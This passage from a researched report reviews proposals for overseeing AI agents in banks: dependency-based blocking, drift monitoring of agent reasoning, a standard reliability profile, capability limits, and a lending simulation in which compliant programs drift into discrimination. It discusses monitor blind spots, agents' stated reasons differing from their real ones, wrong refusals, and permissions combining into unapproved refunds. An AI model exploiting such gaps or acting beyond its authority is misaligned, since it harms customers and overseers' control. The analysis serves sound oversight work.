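The framework's main addition is a rule for containing a failure:

1. Record which agents use the output of which others.
2. Put the agents in order, so that each comes after all those it relies on.
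3. Test every agent and mark the ones that fail.
4. Go through the list again and block every agent that has a failed agent anywhere upstream.

A second score measures how much the failure affects an agent. It adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, but has no effect on which agents stop.

The paper tests the rule on 17 invented agents with 15 links between them. When the agent that executes trades fails its test, the rule blocks six others and leaves ten running. This result is inevitable because the rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure. The simulation therefore shows that the code works, but not whether blocking was the right response. Two of the six blocked agents monitor trading limits and send alerts when the bank breaches them. The bank would lose those alerts just when its trading agent had failed, while still holding any positions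 the agent had taken.

The rule would also be too broad for the dispute agent, which relies on a translation agent. If 5% of customers need translation and the translation agent fails a test, the sensible response is to send their 100 disputes a day to clerks, who would need 25 hours to settle them. The rule would instead block the dispute agent completely and give the clerks 500 hours of work a day. Updates to the foundation model raise the same problem, because the framework suspends every affected agent until it passes validation again. If ten agents used the same model, an update would stop all ten. The framework allows no waivers for the top two tiers.

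The paper's check for drift may be easier to use. Software converts the agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers, averages these over at least 500 approved cases for a top-tier agent, and measures how far the latest 100 cases have moved from that average. However, an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the researchers' simulation used invented numbers instead of text. In the simulation, a common way of setting the alarm, which compares two samples of equal size, flagged about 90% of healthy top-tier agents. After the researchers matched the sample sizes to those used in live monitoring, the check passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven altered ones.

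### A standard profile for each agent

The score and the blocking rule both need an accurate description of each agent, but banks currently write these descriptions in their own terms. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard description, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a September 2026 draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile contains one claim that a test can disprove, namely that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary has four parts, which are shown for the invented bank in the last column below.

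| Part | What the draft offers | The dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | five tiers, from no power to act (T0) to acting without approval inside limits that software enforces (T4) | T4 for refunds up to $500 |
| Operating domain | an open list with 52 candidate uses, one of which is dispute resolution | credit and debit card disputes from the bank's own customers |
| Actions | twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo; the bank lists those it permits and those it prohibits | may read records, write to the customer and pay refunds; may not change access rights or create other agents |
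| Controls | 55 controls in six layers | refund cap, fixed email address, full log, tested shutdown |

One difficulty in filling in the table is that a refund could count as a "bounded" transaction, which the draft treats as partly reversible, or as a movement of funds, which it treats as irreversible. Two sensible banks could easily classify it differently, and the draft's first test of success is whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

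The profile keeps independent validation but divides it into levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent itself, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the boundary gets its own level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of these. If an outsider had verified the dispute agent's actions but the bank had only described its controls without testing them, the whole profile would be Level 1.

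Even Level 1 could be useful, because it compares the documents with how staff have configured the system. If the bank's policy limits refunds to $500 a dispute but the payment tool applies the limit to each payment, the profile would record the conflict before the agent sent two $350 refunds for the same dispute.

A profile also expires, either on a set date or when the agent changes significantly. The example profiles in the draft last a month. The dispute agent changes about three times a month, so its profile would last ten days on average if every change voided it. Under the draft, some changes need only a partial retest or none, but a new model, or a change to the surrounding program that could alter tested behaviour, normally voids the profile. Without automated retesting, the bank would often be running an agent whose profile had expired.

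Some banks let staff build agents on a shared platform, which makes a separate full assessment of each agent impractical. Hsu and colleagues cite 20,000 BNY employees building agents this way and say that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have comparable platforms. They would give the platform a profile stating the most that any agent built on it can do, and the agents would inherit those limits. One breach of the platform's limits would void every profile that depends on it. That is the right response to a breach, but it also means that a single mistake in assessing the platform would undermine all of those profiles, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in their draft.

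The profile covers reliability and leaves fairness, explainability and consumer compliance to other frameworks. The dispute agent could therefore have a Level 3 profile and still send refusal letters that violate Regulation Z, unless the bank added its own legal tests.

No bank has yet reported using a profile. The draft sets out a five-phase programme that starts with agreeing on vocabulary, and its sponsors would stop if profiles proved expensive to produce or didn't help anyone make a decision.

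### Controlling what the agent can do

Others would put more effort into limiting an agent's powers and less into checking its answers. Risk.net's *AI risk management and the shift to capability control* presents this as a way for banks to adopt AI while satisfying their regulators. A practitioner's blog post, *Agent Risk Management*, argues that a firm should assume its agent will make mistakes, list everything the agent can access, and limit the possible damage to what the firm can withstand.

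The post keeps SR 11-7's three parts of validation and its independent challenge. It adds a written limit on the agent's authority and a plan for reducing that authority when results get worse.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give the idea a more exact form:

what the agent may do alone = authority filter (policy filter (everything it could do)).

The policy filter removes whatever the bank never allows, such as a payment to a stranger. The authority filter then removes whatever this agent may not currently do by itself, such as a $700 refund, which goes to a person for review. The agent can do the rest alone. Its authority can shrink automatically after a violation but can grow only with formal approval. After a week of bad refunds, for example, software could cut the dispute agent's cap from $500 to $100 while staff investigated.

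The best argument for limits of this kind is the calculation behind Nagaraj and Lee's proof that detection can't replace prevention, which a bank can do before building anything. Suppose an irreversible error costs at least θ, happens in a share p of sessions, and can't be stopped by reviewers. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least

θ × p / 0.01,

as long as p is below 1%. In their example, an agent sends irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 by mistake in about 0.6% of sessions, which gives a minimum of about $30,000. The invented firm will accept only $2,500, so it has to take away the agent's power to make such transfers.

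If reviewers could block transfers first, they would have to stop about 92% of them to lower the minimum from $30,000 to $2,500. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers using the best display stopped about 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, the minimum would still be about $7,200.

Limits work much less well against bad judgement. The invented bank can block the agent from emailing strangers, but it can't rule out wrong refusals without taking away the agent's power to refuse. Tightening the limits until no judgement remains would leave the bank, in the post's words, with "a very expensive rules engine with a language interface". Software that checks permissions can't distinguish a wrong refusal from a right one, so someone still has to test the agent's decisions.

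Permissions can also combine to allow something the bank never approved, as they did with the two $350 payments. The bank can prevent that case by counting payments per dispute, but only if someone thinks of the combination first.

Unlike the other proposals, capability control is already in use at banks. Examples include the approvals at UBS, the restricted data access at BNY and Scalable Capital's ban on withdrawals by outside assistants, but none of the three has published figures on how much harm these limits prevent. Supervisors are also moving toward capability control. According to Hsu and colleagues, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a reference design in July 2026 for checking an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action.

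### When every agent passes and the bank still discriminates

All of these proposals start with the individual agent, though some then extend to neighbouring agents. The lending study by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues is a hard test for them because no agent in it breaks its own rules.

Besides the proof described earlier, the study includes a simulation of 200 programs that approve or refuse credit. Again the applicants are equally creditworthy, but estimates for the group with short credit histories are less certain (an uncertainty of 0.65 on the study's scale, against 0.30 for the other group). Each program lowers an applicant's score by its level of caution multiplied by the uncertainty of the estimate. All the programs also respond to the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio, and they become a little more cautious as the simulation runs.

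Rising caution lowers the scores of applicants with short histories more than those of other applicants. At a caution level of 0.3, the deductions are 0.195 for applicants with short histories and 0.09 for the others. At a level of 1, they would be 0.65 and 0.30, more than tripling the difference. The effect on approvals is large because the average applicant's true score is 0.5. Over 400 rounds, repeated with 20 sets of random numbers, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41. As in the proof, the checks on individual programs found no violations.

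The researchers then added a monitor that compared approval rates across all 200 programs. Whenever the gap passed 5 points, it reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction that grew with the gap. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The simulated programs follow simple formulas instead of running on language models, and the monitor always had the exact gap. A real bank would have less information, because US fair lending rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race outside mortgage lending, so the bank would have to estimate it. The study also didn't measure how many bad loans or delays the corrections would cause. Santander has not said that it uses the system, and the researchers present it as a research agenda.

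The result still exposes a weakness in the other proposals. The graph framework blocks agents only after one fails a test, and none of these programs would fail. Each could have a valid reliability profile, because the profile excludes fairness, and each refusal would fall within the program's authority. The credit-style formula would give an expected harm of zero unless someone had first defined the gap between groups as a harm and measured it across the bank.

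These programs are barely agents, and ordinary credit models could produce the same gap. Fair lending law is concerned with the pattern of a bank's decisions, so lenders already have reason to test their approvals as a whole. Nobody has the same reason to test the combined effect of a dispute agent, a collections agent and a fraud model on the same customers. Suppose a customer needs a favourable decision from all three, and each independently decides in favour of 95% of established customers and 90% of new ones. Each gap is 5 points, which a reviewer might accept. But 86% of established customers get through all three (0.95^3) and only 73% of new ones (0.90^3), a gap of 13 points.

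De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose a general monitor for harms that nobody has named yet. It compares the mix of decisions a bank's agents make with the expected mix, and gives a score of 1 when the two match exactly. In a second simulation, it raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the agents broke a rule, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that tracked only the prohibited action. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first, which guaranteed the general monitor a head start. The general monitor would also miss discrimination if the overall mix of approvals and refusals stayed the same.

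### What a trial in a bank could measure

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want field trials with hypotheses registered in advance and outside academics who are free to publish whatever they find. They point out that a bank testing its own controls has an incentive to conclude that the controls work. To test limits on authority, they would compare similar work done with and without the limits, counting violations as well as drawbacks such as customer delays and agents restricted by mistake.

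The invented bank could run a trial like this in a month. Half of its disputes would go to the agent as it is now, and half to the same agent with a cap that drops automatically after suspicious refunds. At an error rate of 0.1%, the first group would produce about 30 wrong refunds in 30 days. If the automatic cap prevented half of the errors, the second group would produce about 15, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Finding the errors would be the main expense, because it would take about 13 clerks the whole month to review every case.

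The trial would provide almost no evidence about the faulty update. If such an update happens on one day in 1,000, a 30-day trial has only a 3% chance of including one. So the bank would have to base its daily refund ceiling on how much it is willing to lose before someone notices the fault.
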